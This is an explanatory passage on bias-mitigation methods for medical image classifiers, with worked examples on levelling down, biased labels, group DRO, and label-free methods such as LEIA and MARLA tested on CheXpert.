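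*Hybrid Vision Transformer_GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X_Ray Diagnosis* (2026) also shows that a measure of spread can miss differences between strategies. The spread of AUC between groups didn't differ significantly across the six strategies tested (p = 0.32). The worst group's AUC did differ significantly, and it was lowest for a method that edits images to disguise patients' attributes.

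Levelling down can happen even when the algorithm works correctly. As *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) explains, requiring equal rates doesn't specify what the rate should be. Developers then look for the most accurate model that meets the requirement, and that model often does so by making the better-served group worse off.

### Equal error rates on biased labels

Suppose two groups each have 200 ill and 200 healthy patients, and a model flags 180 of the ill and 20 of the healthy in both, so it is equally good for both groups. But doctors have recorded the 50 mildest cases in the second group as healthy. The model flags 30 of those 50 and all 150 of the more severe cases.

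Measured against the recorded labels, the model's false positive rate is 10% in the first group and (20 + 30)/250 = 20% in the second, so it seems to over-diagnose the second group. To equalise the rates, the developer raises that group's threshold until the model flags only 25 of the 250 patients recorded as healthy. If those 25 are 10 healthy patients and 15 mild cases, the model's true sensitivity in the second group has fallen from 90% to 82.5%.

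The recorded sensitivities still differ, at 90% and 100%. To equalise those too, the model has to miss 15 of the severe cases, which lowers the true sensitivity to 75%. The two groups then look identical in the audit, but the model misses 10% of ill patients in one and 25% in the other. The developer has created this gap, and correct labels for a sample of patients would have prevented it.

### More weight for a group with a weak signal

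In the earlier bell-curve example, the disease is fainter in group 2 than in group 1. A model trained mostly on group 1 uses a cut-off of about 1, which gives 84% accuracy for group 1 and 67% for group 2.

Group DRO gives group 2 more weight because its loss is higher, and this moves the cut-off towards 0.5. Accuracy in group 2 rises to 69%, the most that this measurement allows, so further weight on the group cannot raise it any more. Accuracy in group 1 falls to 81%. The gap shrinks from 17 points to 12, but more than half of that reduction comes from the drop in group 1's accuracy.

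If a developer insists on equal accuracy and can set a separate cut-off for each group, group 1's accuracy has to fall to 69%. One way to do this is to raise its cut-off to 2.27, but the model then misses 61% of that group's ill patients. This does not help group 2, which needs a better measurement.

### Methods that need no group labels

If choosing the wrong groups is the problem, a method that doesn't ask for groups is attractive. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Beyond Known Groups with Low-rank Adaptation*, propose one called LEIA. It looks for patterns in the model's own mistakes:

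1. Train a model in the ordinary way on 80% of the training data, then freeze it.
2. Run it on the other 20% and weight each example in proportion to exp(γℓ), where ℓ is its loss. With γ = 1, an example with a loss of 3 counts about 18 times as much as one with a loss of 0.1.
3. Find the few directions in the model's features along which these weighted examples vary most.
4. Learn a small correction to the model's scores that can use only those directions.

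A revised version, MARLA, raised the worst group's accuracy from 69.1% to 90.1% on the bird photographs and from 57.6% to 82.8% on the celebrity photographs, without using group labels, even to choose settings. On MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which some groups are rare, that accuracy rose only from 66.4% to 69.7%. This fits Yang and colleagues' finding that work on the last layer helps more with spurious correlations than with rare groups. On CheXpert, the worst group's accuracy rose from 41.7% to 75.3%, while average accuracy fell from 88.6% to 79.6%.

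Anyone using the method still needs to know why the classifier does worse for a group. A correct prediction also has a high loss if the label is wrong, so biased labels can steer the correction towards the bias. Gourabathina and colleagues list noisy labels among the method's limitations and add that it can't recover features the frozen model never learned.

They also prove that training for a list of known groups can make a model do worse on an unlisted group than ordinary training would. This was not the usual result in their experiments. On CheXpert, group DRO using only patients' race still reached 69.6% accuracy on the worst group defined by race and gender together, compared with 41.7% for ordinary training. One likely reason is that rare labels are a large part of the problem in CheXpert, and balancing them helps no matter which groups the developer picks.

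### Is it better to do nothing?

Alloula and colleagues conclude that when developers don't know what is causing a gap, it may be better not to use these methods at all, even simple rebalancing. Their own figures support this advice less strongly than its wording suggests. Reweighting by the visible group lowered the worse-served group's accuracy by about 1 point, while reweighting by label and cue raised it by about 7. With effects of that size, reweighting would improve that group's accuracy on average if the developer had more than about a 13% chance of picking the right groups.

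But that calculation covers only two methods and one cause. Other methods did more damage, and biased labels or a weak signal could make the odds much worse. The developer must also be able to recognise a failure. In the same experiments, the ordinary X-ray model was 89.8% accurate on biased validation data but 65.9% accurate on unbiased test data, so a developer who compared models on the biased data could easily choose the wrong one.

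Leaving a known gap uncorrected also harms people in the worse-served group for as long as the model is in use. If a model misses 30% of ill patients in one group and 10% in another, it misses 200 more of every 1,000 ill patients in the first group than it would at the second group's rate. Not knowing the cause is a reason to hold back an untested correction, but it doesn't justify using the model on that group without precautions. A hospital can restrict the model's use or have a specialist check its results while the developer tests for the cause.

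Some improvements depend less on knowing the cause. Zong and colleagues found that choosing among ordinary models by their worst group's AUC improved that AUC without a significant loss overall. Developers without group labels can choose the model with the highest accuracy on its worst class. Yang and colleagues found that this method fell an average of 1.8 points short of the best available choice for the worst group, compared with 15.0 points when choosing by overall accuracy. They also found that pretraining on larger and more varied image collections consistently helped the worst group. All of these methods still rely on the recorded labels, so developers should first check a sample of labels from each group.
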